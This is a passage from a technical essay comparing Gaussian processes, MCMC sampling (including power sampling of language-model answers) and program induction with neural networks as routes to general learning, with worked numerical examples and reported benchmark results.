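k(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′))/L),

where L sets the width. M starts as the identity, so all directions count equally. The method fits a function f by ordinary kernel regression, then replaces M with the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training examples, and repeats. Suppose each example has two inputs and only the first affects the answer. The fitted function then has a slope close to (s, 0) at each point, so the new M has a large entry for the first input and almost nothing for the second. In the next round, the kernel nearly ignores the irrelevant input.

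Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that trained neural networks do much the same thing, and that the weights in each layer come to reflect this average of slopes. They also report state-of-the-art results on tabular data. If they are right, a fixed kernel is a limitation of how people have used kernels rather than of kernels in general. The method still needs the computation to compare all pairs of examples. A single matrix M can also only rescale and mix the original inputs, which produces much weaker features than a deep network builds over dozens of layers. Nobody has trained anything like a language model this way.

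### What Bayesian ideas explain

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who led the work on deep kernels, has since made a different case for the Bayesian tradition. In his lecture slides *How do we build a general intelligence?*, Wilson (2024) argues that probability theory explains why huge neural networks generalise at all. By older reasoning, a model with more parameters than data points should memorise the data and fail on anything new.

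Wilson separates flexibility from complexity. What a system can learn depends on which solutions are possible for it and on the prior probability of each. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel is equivalent to a model with infinitely many parameters, but it doesn't overfit badly because it gives most of its probability to simple functions. Wilson thinks large networks are similar. He cites evidence that GPT-3 produces simple sequences with exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and that language models are biased towards simplicity even before training.

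A bound in the slides makes this quantitative. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where n is the number of examples and C is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the trained model. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits can do at most 5.9 percentage points worse on new data. If it needs a million bits, the allowance is 59 points, which guarantees almost nothing. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a very large network can still have a good guarantee if its training leaves it compressible.

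Wilson uses the same reasoning against the "no free lunch" theorems, which formalise Domingos's point that no learner can beat random guessing without some assumption beyond the data. Real data sets are highly structured, so a single learner that favours simplicity could do well on a great many of them. He concludes that general intelligence should be possible in the real world, although he thinks machines that discover scientific theories like general relativity are over 100 years away.

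This account of why general learners can exist is persuasive, but it gives little support to Gaussian processes as a rival to neural networks. Wilson's examples of general learners are neural networks, and his practical recommendation is *Bayesian model averaging*, which combines the predictions from many settings of a network's weights in proportion to their posterior probability. In one of his experiments, on images with a fifth of the labels corrupted, averaging over networks largely removed the range of sizes in which a bigger network does worse. Getting good samples from the posterior over a network's weights is hard, however.

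### The forecasts of 2017

WIRED's article described a "rise of the Bayesians" at companies that had grown wary of neural networks. Uber had just bought Geometric Intelligence, a startup founded by the psychologist Gary Marcus and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge specialist in Gaussian processes. Marcus said there were problems in language and driverless cars "where you're never going to have enough data" for brute-force deep learning. Prowler, another startup, hoped that Gaussian processes would help its agents adapt quickly to games and eventually the real world.

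Some of the people the article covered came close to predicting that Gaussian processes would overtake deep learning, though the article itself did not. Ben Vigoda's startup Gamalon worked on *probabilistic programming*, in which a programmer writes a model as a program with random choices and the computer infers which choices best explain the data. Vigoda said it was "very, very clear" that his techniques would replace neural networks in every application.

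Researchers in these fields were often more careful. In *Learning Probabilistic Programs Using Backpropagation*, Pfeffer (May 2017) conceded that probabilistic models had not matched deep networks on many tasks, and proposed training them by backpropagation instead. In *Don't Panic* (2016), Neil Lawrence, a prominent advocate of Gaussian processes, compared the excitement about deep learning to an earlier bandwagon around information theory. But he wanted to bring his field's mathematics to deep learning rather than defeat it. By January 2018 Ghahramani was Uber's chief scientist, and an article reposted by Low (2018) quotes him as wanting "a rock-solid framework for deep learning" that also made uncertainty easier to represent.

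The forecasts were most clearly wrong about language. WIRED assumed that neural networks need vast amounts of carefully labelled data, which was fair at the time. But networks can learn language by predicting the next token, which requires no labels, so the data shortage Marcus expected did not arrive for years. His complaint that networks learn inefficiently has held up better, since Sutskever now makes much the same one. However, Sutskever is looking for a better way to train networks, and few people would now expect a Gaussian process to solve the problem on its own.

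### Where they are used, and what has replaced them

Gaussian processes do best when each data point is hard to obtain and the next one must be chosen carefully. Snelson (2006), in *Gaussian process models for machine learning*, traces their use from time-series prediction in the 1940s to *kriging* in the 1970s and the modelling of slow computer simulations in the 1980s. Kriging, which estimates quantities such as ore grades between drill holes, is still standard in spatial statistics, where inputs have only two or three dimensions and a fixed notion of distance makes sense. Marinescu (2026), in *The Connection between Kriging and Large Neural Networks*, expects even this field to become more closely tied to AI.

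The other main use is *Bayesian optimisation*, which means choosing what to try next. In the example with y = 1 at x = 0 and y = 0 at x = 2, suppose we want the highest value of y. A common rule is to test wherever the mean plus two standard deviations is largest. That sum is 1.00 at x = 0, where we already know y, 1.72 at x = 1, 2.00 at x = 5 and 2.20 at x = −1. Of these four points, we would therefore test x = −1, which is close to the good result but on its unexplored side.

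Whetlab, a startup that Twitter bought in 2015, used this method to choose the design settings of neural networks. Wilson's slides describe using deep kernels to choose which protein sequences to test, and *Active learning in open experimental environments* (2022) applies them to automated laboratory experiments. A Gaussian process could plausibly contribute to a highly capable general system as a tool for tuning it or as one the system uses to plan experiments, but this is a much smaller role than the one people discussed in the 1990s.

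Researchers are now applying pretrained networks to the small-data problems that used to be the best argument for Gaussian processes. TabPFN, by Hollmann and colleagues, is a transformer for tables of data. Its developers train it on millions of artificial tables, each generated from a random rule, and it learns to predict hidden answers from the rest of the table. A user gives it a real table as context, and it returns a probability distribution for each missing answer in one pass, without changing its weights or fitting a kernel.

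TabPFN is still Bayesian in spirit, because the artificial tables it is trained on act as the prior. If those tables come from a Gaussian process, the network learns to imitate that process's predictions closely. But developers can use any prior they can simulate, including ones with no exact formula, and most of the computation for inference is done once, in advance. TabPFN's main rivals on small tables were ensembles of decision trees, so it adopted the reasoning behind Gaussian processes more than it replaced them in practice.

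Language models have also been applied to time series, one of the oldest uses of Gaussian processes. Wilson's slides present work he co-wrote in which language models forecast numerical series without any training on the task.

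## Markov chain Monte Carlo

Wilson recommends averaging over many settings of a neural network's weights. This requires drawing settings from the network's posterior distribution, which, unlike a Gaussian process's, has no exact formula. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws them with a random walk that, in the long run, visits each setting in proportion to its probability. Since 2025, researchers have also run the walk through possible answers instead of weights, to get better answers from language models without training them further.

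### A walk that needs only ratios

The Metropolis rule that Whitelam and colleagues used to train networks assumes that the algorithm is as likely to propose a step from x to x′ as the step back. The general version, Metropolis–Hastings, drops that assumption. Write π(x) for the weight of state x in the distribution we want, and q(x′|x) for the chance of proposing x′ when the walk is at x. The algorithm repeats three steps:

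1. Propose a new state x′ by drawing from q(x′|x).
2. Calculate A = min{1, π(x′)q(x|x′) / (π(x)q(x′|x))}.
3. Move to x′ with probability A. Otherwise stay at x and count it again.

The ratio π(x′)/π(x) steers the walk towards states with more weight. The ratio of the q terms corrects for a proposal rule that generates some states too often.

Suppose a tiny language model writes ab 44% of the time, and ba and bb 28% each. We want to draw strings in proportion to the squares of those probabilities, so the weights are 0.194, 0.078 and 0.078. For each proposal, we sample a fresh string from the model. If the walk is at ab and the proposal is ba, then A = (0.28² × 0.44)/(0.44² × 0.28) = 0.64, so the walk accepts the move 64% of the time. It always accepts the reverse move. Over a long run, the walk spends 55% of its time at ab and 22% at each of the others, in proportion to the weights.

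We ran the walk without calculating those shares. Turning the weights into probabilities means dividing each by their total, 0.35, but that total appears in both π(x′) and π(x), so it cancels in their ratio. With three strings, the total is easy to calculate. But with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 679 tokens, and nobody can add up their weights. For a network's posterior, the total is an integral over every possible setting of the network's parameters. MCMC avoids both calculations because it compares only two candidates at a time.

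The guarantee is also very general. As Karan and Du note in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), the walk converges to the target distribution as long as it can eventually reach every region with any probability and doesn't return to the same state in a fixed cycle. But the guarantee doesn't limit how long this takes. The *mixing time*, which is the number of steps the walk needs to get close to the target distribution, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

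Separated modes are the usual cause. If two valleys of low loss are separated by a ridge high enough that βΔU = 20, the walk should visit a point on the ridge e⁻²⁰ times as often as a point on the valley floor, or about once for every 500 million visits to the latter. A walk that takes small steps has to cross the ridge to reach the other valley, so it will probably stay where it started. Larger steps could clear the ridge, but in a space with millions of dimensions, a large random step almost always lands where the loss is high, and the algorithm rejects it. A walk stuck in one valley can also look as if it has converged.

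### Sampling a network's weights

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested how well MCMC works on modern networks when computing power is hardly a constraint. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which proposes much better steps than random noise does. HMC gives the current weights a random push and then simulates a particle sliding over the posterior. The particle follows the posterior's slope, so it can travel far without landing somewhere improbable. After a long slide, HMC accepts or rejects the particle's final position.

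The slope is a gradient, so HMC needs backpropagation just as ordinary training does, but far more of it. To sample the weights of a 20-layer image classifier, Izmailov and colleagues used 40,960 CIFAR-10 images and spread the work over hundreds of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required the gradient over all the images. They ran three chains of 290 samples, including the first 50 in each that they discarded, for a total of about 61 million passes through the data, whereas ordinary training of such a network typically takes a few hundred.

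If HMC on Chinchilla needed 61 million passes through the model's training data, it would take about 3.6 × 10³¹ operations. A single chain with far fewer samples might be enough, but in this experiment even the first usable sample came after 3.5 million passes. Izmailov and colleagues wanted a trustworthy sample from the posterior against which to judge methods that need less compute, and they don't propose HMC as a practical method.

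On familiar data from two sets of photographs and a set of film reviews, HMC was more accurate than all the other methods compared, including a single network and large ensembles of separately trained networks. Even a short run of 80 samples classified about 87% of the film reviews correctly. HMC also mixed better than the theory might suggest. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a single chain captured nearly as much variety as several chains together. Some individual weights had clearly not mixed, but this may matter little, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the output.

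When Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 test pictures in 16 ways, at five levels of severity, HMC was the least robust of the methods. Even a single network trained by gradient descent did better when the corruption was severe. One plausible reason is that the posterior leaves a weight close to random if the training data don't constrain it, and corrupted pictures cause such weights to affect the output. Sharpening the posterior, so that better-fitting settings count for more, made HMC considerably more robust, but this departs from Bayes' rule.

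This finding counts against the Bayesian case, since people often recommend these methods for conditions that differ from the training data, which a general system would meet constantly. HMC did somewhat better at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Given one ordinary picture and one of a house number, it was less confident about the house number 88% of the time, compared with 85% for ensembles, but a specialised detector scored 99%.

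Some samplers need less computation than HMC. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011, adds a calibrated amount of noise to gradient descent and works on small batches of data. It omits the accept-or-reject test, so it samples from a slightly wrong distribution. By Izmailov and colleagues' measure, its predictions were about as close to HMC's as those of an ordinary ensemble. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of Bayesian averaging by training several networks with gradient descent and averaging their predictions.

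Specialists still disagree about MCMC. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) considers it more faithful to the posterior than variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, but says that MCMC needs a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026) argues for trying sampling again. It concedes that samplers used to get stuck in regions of low probability and that many needed the whole data set at every step. Better samplers could remove some of these problems, but they would have to improve by a factor of many thousands to compete with gradient descent for training large models.

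### Sampling whole answers

Karan and Du apply Metropolis–Hastings to a language model's answers without changing its weights. If p(x) is the probability that the model writes the complete answer x, they sample answers in proportion to p(x)^α. They usually set α = 4, so an answer that the model is twice as likely to write as another is sampled 16 times as often. The method needs no answer key, only the probabilities that the model already computes.

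Developers already sharpen a model's output by lowering its *temperature*, which raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales the results. This differs from sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probabilities of whole strings to the power α. In the example of the two-letter strings, the model starts with *a* 44% of the time, always producing the same string, and with *b* 56% of the time, split evenly between two strings. For α = 2, low temperature squares the combined probability of the two *b* strings, so the output starts with *b* 62% of the time. The power distribution squares each string's probability separately, which gives a weight of 0.44² = 0.194 for starting with *a* and 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 for starting with *b*, so the output starts with *a* 55% of the time.

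*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. A model asked for 2 + 2 makes a plan 40% of the time and then gets the answer right 95% of the time. Otherwise it guesses and is right 55% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 71%. With α = 4, low temperature makes the model guess more often, because guessing is the more likely first step, and accuracy reaches only about 74%. The power distribution favours the most probable answer, which is the planned and correct one, and accuracy rises to 86%. The method relies on the model's most probable answer being correct, since sharpening would make a wrong one more frequent too.

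Karan and Du let the model write 192 tokens. They then choose a random earlier position, have the model rewrite everything after it at low temperature, and accept or reject the new version. After ten such attempts, the model adds another 192 tokens and the process repeats. They compared this with training on mathematics problems using GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. They tested both approaches on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

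| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
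| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling comes within 4 percentage points of reinforcement learning in mathematics and beats it at programming, which is impressive for a method with no training. But low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement, including 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each score has a standard error of up to 4 points. The very large gap for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because in that case training made the model worse.

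Some of the gains were smaller in later measurements. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B already scored 64.0% on HumanEval with ordinary sampling, almost double Karan and Du's figure. Power sampling raised this to 76.2%, a gain of 12 points instead of 29. Differences in prompts or grading presumably explain the discrepancy. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, reran the method eight times on MATH500 with the same model and averaged 67.4%, down from the original 70.6%.

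Majority voting is much simpler and also competitive. Ji and colleagues drew 16 ordinary answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each MATH500 problem and took the most common one. This scored 78.9%, higher than both power sampling and reinforcement learning. However, voting did worse than power sampling on several other tests, and it is hard to see how it could be applied to tasks such as essay writing.

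### The cost, and how researchers reduced it

Rewriting makes the model generate far more text than it finally returns. For an answer of T tokens, with blocks of B tokens and N attempts per block, Karan and Du estimate that the model generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as usual. With T = 679, their average on MATH500, this is 8.84 times. The multiple grows with the length of the answer, so at the same settings a 30,000-token chain of reasoning would take about 390 times the usual number of tokens.

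The delay is longer than you would expect from the token count, because each attempt must be accepted or rejected before the next can begin. Azizi and colleagues measured delays of 16 to 28 times the usual on MATH500. They also proved that with ten attempts per block, the method takes at least six times as long as ordinary generation, regardless of how it is implemented.

Slow mixing is a problem here too. Zhou and colleagues consider a model that must choose between a proof by induction and one by contradiction. If it chooses at token 20 of 2,000, a rewrite that starts at a random token includes that choice only 1% of the time, and otherwise just changes details of the proof already chosen. They therefore start rewrites where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, which tends to happen at real decisions. In an idealised model of reasoning, they prove that the mixing time then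 grows with the number of decisions instead of the number of tokens. On MATH500, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 67.4% to 71.9%.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same signal to save time. It skips blocks in which the model was never very uncertain, and in the rest it rewrites mostly near the uncertain tokens. It was up to 12.6 times faster than the original method, with similar accuracy. It samples only approximately from the power distribution, because it leaves out part of the correction in the acceptance formula. Guo and colleagues found that this had little effect when rewriting stayed within the current block.

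Two other groups removed the random walk. Ji and colleagues showed that sampling from the power distribution is equivalent to sampling at low temperature with an extra factor for each candidate token. This factor measures how probable the token's best continuations are. The group estimates it by generating several short continuations of each candidate. In the slowest case they tested, this reduced the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 13 seconds.

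Azizi and colleagues generate 64 answers in parallel, periodically deleting those that fit the power distribution badly and copying those that fit it well. This takes between 0.8 and 3.3 times as long as ordinary generation, and its accuracy mostly equals or exceeds that of the random walk. The method generates far more text than the walk does on a typical MATH500 problem, but it is fast because a graphics processor can work on all the answers at once. It would be much less attractive to a company whose processors are already busy.

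So the useful discovery may be the power distribution itself, with MCMC as the first and slowest way to sample from it.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Karan and Du chose the power distribution to test the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model no new reasoning and only makes it more likely to give good answers that it could already produce. If so, sharpening the original model's distribution directly should have much the same effect, and for small models it roughly does.

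Other results fit this account. When Azizi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to 16 attempts at each MATH500 problem, the model solved about 98% of them at least once with power sampling, while the version trained by reinforcement learning levelled off near 90%. The trained version had become better on the first attempt, but its later attempts were too similar to the first. Ji and colleagues found that power sampling raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 6 to 10 points, depending on the sampler, but added at most 1 point once the model had been through reinforcement learning, as we would expect if reinforcement learning had already done most of the sharpening.

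But similar scores don't show that two methods do the same thing. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so if the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than a right one, power sampling will widen the gap. Reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen, in the strict sense that it can reverse the order, because the reward adds information the model lacks about which answers are correct.

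Reinforcement learning also starts each round of training from the model that the previous round produced, so an answer that was extremely improbable at first can become likely enough to find later. Karan and Du's comparison hardly tests this, since their reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer only from 600 to 671 tokens. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose by 62 percentage points. On the 2026 AIME, the best score that Zhou and colleagues obtained from any model was 13.1%, up from 4.8%. Their models were much smaller than R1-Zero, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but no sampler has yet produced an improvement close to R1-Zero's.

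Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to "contain" an answer. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who can check every attempt may reasonably say the model had the ability before training, while someone who needs a single reliable answer may reasonably say training created it. The sharpening account seems largely right for short training runs on small models, but it is much less certain for the long runs that developers now pay for.

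### Chips built to sample

Some hardware designers see the amount of computation MCMC needs as a reason to build a different kind of chip. An ordinary chip uses energy to suppress electrical noise, then uses more to compute random numbers. A chip built for sampling would use the noise in its circuits to take the random steps. Neural networks gained so much from graphics processors that it is reasonable to ask whether MCMC only lacks the right hardware.

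For the uses described so far, the answer seems to be no, because generating random numbers is a tiny part of the work. HMC needs them only at the start and end of each slide, and Izmailov and colleagues computed 70,248 gradients in between. A language model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations to produce each token, then makes one random choice.

A sampling chip could save much more energy if its physics also replaced the model. The chip might consist of many noisy switches, each more or less likely to turn on depending on its neighbours, so that the whole device settles into probable patterns. But this means replacing the transformer with a class of model that suits the chip. The energy saved per step would matter only if the new models could learn language, mathematics and other subjects about as well as transformers do.

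Faster steps don't fix slow mixing either. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), which is about embedded and analog hardware, calls MCMC the gold standard for sampling from complex posteriors, but warns that the computation it needs typically rises rapidly with the number of dimensions. In the example of the two valleys, a chip that took steps a thousand times faster could cross a ridge with βΔU of 27 in the time an ordinary chip needs for 20. That ridge is only slightly higher, and a larger model may have far higher ones. A more conventional solution may be to redesign the algorithm for ordinary graphics processors, which removed much of the delay in the work on power sampling.

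### Starting from random weights

Power sampling gets all of its ability from the language model's training. In an untrained model with random weights, every token would be about as probable as any other, and so would every answer of a given length. Raising equal probabilities to the fourth power leaves them equal, so the sampler would return gibberish.

Power sampling could still be valuable as a component, because it needs no checker, whereas reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to general requests, Karan and Du's sampler did slightly better than reinforcement learning with all three models, although low temperature did even better with Phi-3.5-mini. However, the most probable answer to an open question is often the most conventional one. Guo and colleagues point out that in open-ended writing, a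 model's uncertainty may reflect freedom of style instead of an important decision. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had poor judgement, and these experiments give no evidence that sharpening would correct it.

Sampling a network's weights, by contrast, can start from random weights and do all of the learning. In principle, it could produce a highly capable general system, but that system would still be a neural network. With HMC, training would also still rely on backpropagation, and it would take vastly more computation than gradient descent. To be an alternative to neural networks, MCMC would have to sample another kind of model, such as computer programs.

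## Learning programs instead of network weights

A short program can state a rule exactly. "Write n copies of a, then n copies of b" works for n = 3 and for n = 3 million, and someone who has seen ab, aabb and aaabbb will probably guess it. Program induction, the search for a program that reproduces the data, favours short programs because a long one can just list the examples it was given. A learner of this kind might need only a few examples, and people could read what it learned, but finding the program is difficult.

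### Shorter programs count for more

Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a formula in the 1960s. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the modern version. The probability of seeing data that begin with the string x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−l), summed over every program whose output begins with x,

where l is the program's length in bits. If we fed a universal computer coin flips instead of a program, any particular program of length l would come up with probability 2^(−l), so P(x) is the chance that the output starts with x. The probability that the next bit is a is then P(xa)/P(x).

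Suppose only three programs fit the data so far. One is 10 bits long and predicts that the next bit is a 1, and the other two are 13 bits long and predict a 0. The short program has a weight of 1/1,024 and the long ones have 1/8,192 each, so the probability that the next bit is a 1 is 80%.

The method uses a weighted mixture of predictors, and Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff induction* that such a mixture never does much worse than any one of its members. If a member has weight 2^(−l), the mixture's total loss exceeds that member's by at most l bits, however long the sequence. A rule that takes 100 bits to write down has weight 2^(−100), so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits more than that rule's, even over a trillion predictions.

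Unfortunately, no computer can run it. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows that better engineering can't fix this. Suppose some program could learn to predict every computable sequence. We could then build a new sequence by running the program at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of 50% or less. The new sequence is computable, because the program is, yet the program never learns to predict it. So every predictor we can run fails to learn some computable sequence. Approximations don't solve the problem either. Sterkenburg shows that we can approach P(x) steadily from below, but the predictions are ratios of such numbers, so more computing time may make them worse before it makes them better.

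A practical learner doesn't need to predict every computable sequence, though, and people certainly can't. Running time is a more serious problem.

### What 100 bits cost

Leonid Levin's 1973 search algorithm is the standard way to look for short programs on a real computer. It runs all the candidates in parallel and gives each a share of the time proportional to 2^(−l), where l is the program's length, so a program that loops forever wastes only its own share. The search stops when a program's output passes a check. According to *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011), if the right program takes time t and has prior probability P, the search ends within time 2t/P.

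A 100-bit program is about as long as 12 characters of text. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, so the bound for such a program is 2.5 × 10³⁰ times its own running time. If the program runs for 1,000 steps, the bound is about four billion times the number of operations used to train Chinchilla. A computer a thousand times faster would extend the search to programs only 10 bits longer.

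The bound also depends heavily on the programming language. If a built-in command shortens the right program by 20 bits, that program becomes a million times more probable and the bound falls by the same factor. Any universal computer can run a translator for any other, so in theory the choice of language matters only up to a constant, but a 100-bit translator multiplies the bound by 10³⁰. Sterkenburg points out that the complexity of a particular sequence can differ by any amount between two languages, and that many people consider this a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory.

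### Learning from a handful of examples

Practical program learners give up the guarantee. They use a small language suited to the task, and many sample programs instead of listing them all. MCMC works on programs much as it does on weights, except that each step replaces a random piece of the current program, and the score depends on both the program's length and how well it fits the data.

Brenden Lake and colleagues produced the best-known success in 2015 on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. It contains 1,623 characters, according to *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey of the field. Their method, Bayesian Program Learning, represents each character as a program that draws it stroke by stroke, with some randomness. Given one example of a new character, the method matched people at recognising other examples and beat common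 deep networks. It could also draw new examples, and *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that human judges typically couldn't tell its drawings from people's.

"One example" is a little misleading, because the system already had a good deal of knowledge about how people draw characters. Lake and colleagues list "learning to learn" among the method's three key ingredients in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019). The system's advantage over networks also shrank. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) reports that deep networks had become close to optimal at recognising characters from one example, though that is only one of the challenge's five tasks, all of which a single model is supposed to perform.

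Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, studied a much broader class of rules. They gave a sampler strings from 56 formal languages, each a set of strings defined by an abstract rule. The sampler built programs from general operations, such as joining strings, testing whether two strings are equal, flipping a coin and calling a function again. For the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, the learned program in effect writes an a, runs itself again with probability 2/3, then writes a b. It can generate every string in the language, with the correct probabilities.

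Fewer than 10 strings were often enough. The learner had almost mastered aⁿbⁿcⁿ after about 10, while a system that only memorised strings would have needed around 100,000 to score as well. It also learned a close approximation to a textbook-style English grammar from a few hundred sentences, although these consisted of parts of speech, not words. It failed to learn some languages, including one that allows any string with equal numbers of a, b and c. That rule is easy to describe in English but awkward to express with the learner's building blocks.

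Some linguists objected that the model learns "strings, not structures". Piantadosi and Yang answer in *Reply to Murphy and Leivada* (2022) that it couldn't generalise as it does without structure. They seem to be right, since the program above builds the nesting explicitly. Scale is a bigger worry than structure, because finding the program for one small language took between a minute and seven days.

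*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) tried to shorten the search and compared its method directly with people. It used 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another. For example, one rule repeats each number, so [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. The 389 participants saw a list, typed their prediction and then saw the answer, up to 11 times per rule. They averaged 52% correct, and nearly all got the repeating rule within three examples.

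The model, MPL, samples *metaprograms*, which are instructions for revising a program. For the doubling rule, the first instruction stores the examples as a program that only repeats them. The second splits each example into its first number and the rest, and the third compares the pieces and replaces whatever differs with a variable. The resulting program is "write the first number twice, then do the same to the rest of the list". MPL is much more likely to find these three instructions by chance than to find the finished program directly.

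With 500,000 search steps per trial, MPL and Fleet (Yang and Piantadosi's sampler) both performed about as well as people. Systems that tried programs exhaustively did no better than the weakest quarter of participants. With only 5,000 steps, Fleet got much worse, while MPL kept at least 84% of its success rate. MPL stayed within the human range even with 50 steps. Performance with few steps matters because people took a median of 14.7 seconds to answer, which may not be enough time for many more than 50.

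But Rule and colleagues chose most of the rules to suit the kinds of reasoning they had built into MPL. MPL properly solved non-recursive problems in 97% of runs but recursive ones in only 34%, because it had just one limited instruction for recursion. It never managed to add up or reverse a list, which people did more than half the time. The experiment is good evidence that search can be fast when the instructions fit the problem, but it doesn't show where those instructions would come from.

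### Moving the prior into a network

If a preference for simple programs makes these learners efficient, perhaps a network could acquire that preference without searching through programs. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried this on Yang and Piantadosi's 56 languages. They wrote a symbolic model that generates formal languages, with simple ones more likely. In each of 25,000 rounds, they trained a copy of a network on a few strings from one generated language and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn faster.

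The finished network learned new languages from about as few examples as the program sampler, whereas an identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The finished network was also far faster than the sampler, taking at most five minutes per language and sometimes 10 milliseconds. It could train on 8.6 million words of parents' speech to children, far too much for the sampler. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, used a similar method for learning concepts.

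This applies TabPFN's idea to invented languages instead of invented tables. The symbolic system generates the training examples beforehand, so solving a new problem doesn't require a search through programs.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish et al., 2026) disputes that the network acquired a prior at all. It argues that the network had a good starting point and that training stopped before it could spoil it. When training continued, the network overfitted in all 56 languages. The paper also objects to the scoring, which considered only each language's 25 most common strings. After training on 1,000 strings of aⁿbⁿ, none with n above 16, the network could identify where a string should end only up to n = 38. After 100,000 strings it reached n = 45, whereas Yang and Piantadosi's program has no limit.

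How much this matters depends on what the learner is for. In that language, strings with n above 38 turn up about once in 5 million, so failing on them would hardly affect anyone who only wants predictions. But the network was also imperfect on ordinary strings, with an average loss about 12% above the best possible. For arithmetic or software, a rule that fails above 38 is useless. McCoy and Griffiths have shown fairly convincingly that fast learning doesn't require symbolic search at run time, but exact rules still seem to need something like a program. A network could write such a program and have an ordinary computer run it.

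### Chollet's case for guided search

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wants to combine the two approaches, roughly by having a network guide the search for a program that then does the exact reasoning. In his view, programs generalise well from a few examples, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, while networks need far more data but are good at quick guesses about what looks promising.

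With 100 commands to choose from, there are 10²⁰ programs of ten commands. If a network could narrow each choice to five plausible commands, fewer than 10 million programs would be left, and a laptop could try them all. But if the network leaves out the right command even once, the right program won't be among them. This is more likely on unfamiliar problems, which are the ones Chollet cares about most.

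Chollet thinks reasoning models have already moved in this direction. Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!*, quote his description of OpenAI's o3 as "natural language program search and execution within token space". On this view, a chain of reasoning is a program written in English, and the model searches for a good one. Hanley and colleagues also want general agents to search through programs, but they have doubts about o3 as an example. One open imitation of OpenAI's models uses explicit search. Another system's developers tried search and failed, then claimed to match o1 without it. Hanley and colleagues suggest that guided search may not yet be much better than training the network for longer.

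A chain of reasoning is also a program only in a very loose sense. A computer executes Python the same way every time, while a language model carries out its own English instructions and may get them wrong. If such chains count as programs, Chollet's approach is already part of the leading systems. If they don't, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a problem for his view, since it learned unfamiliar games without being given a separate symbolic search engine.

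### Scaling probabilistic programs

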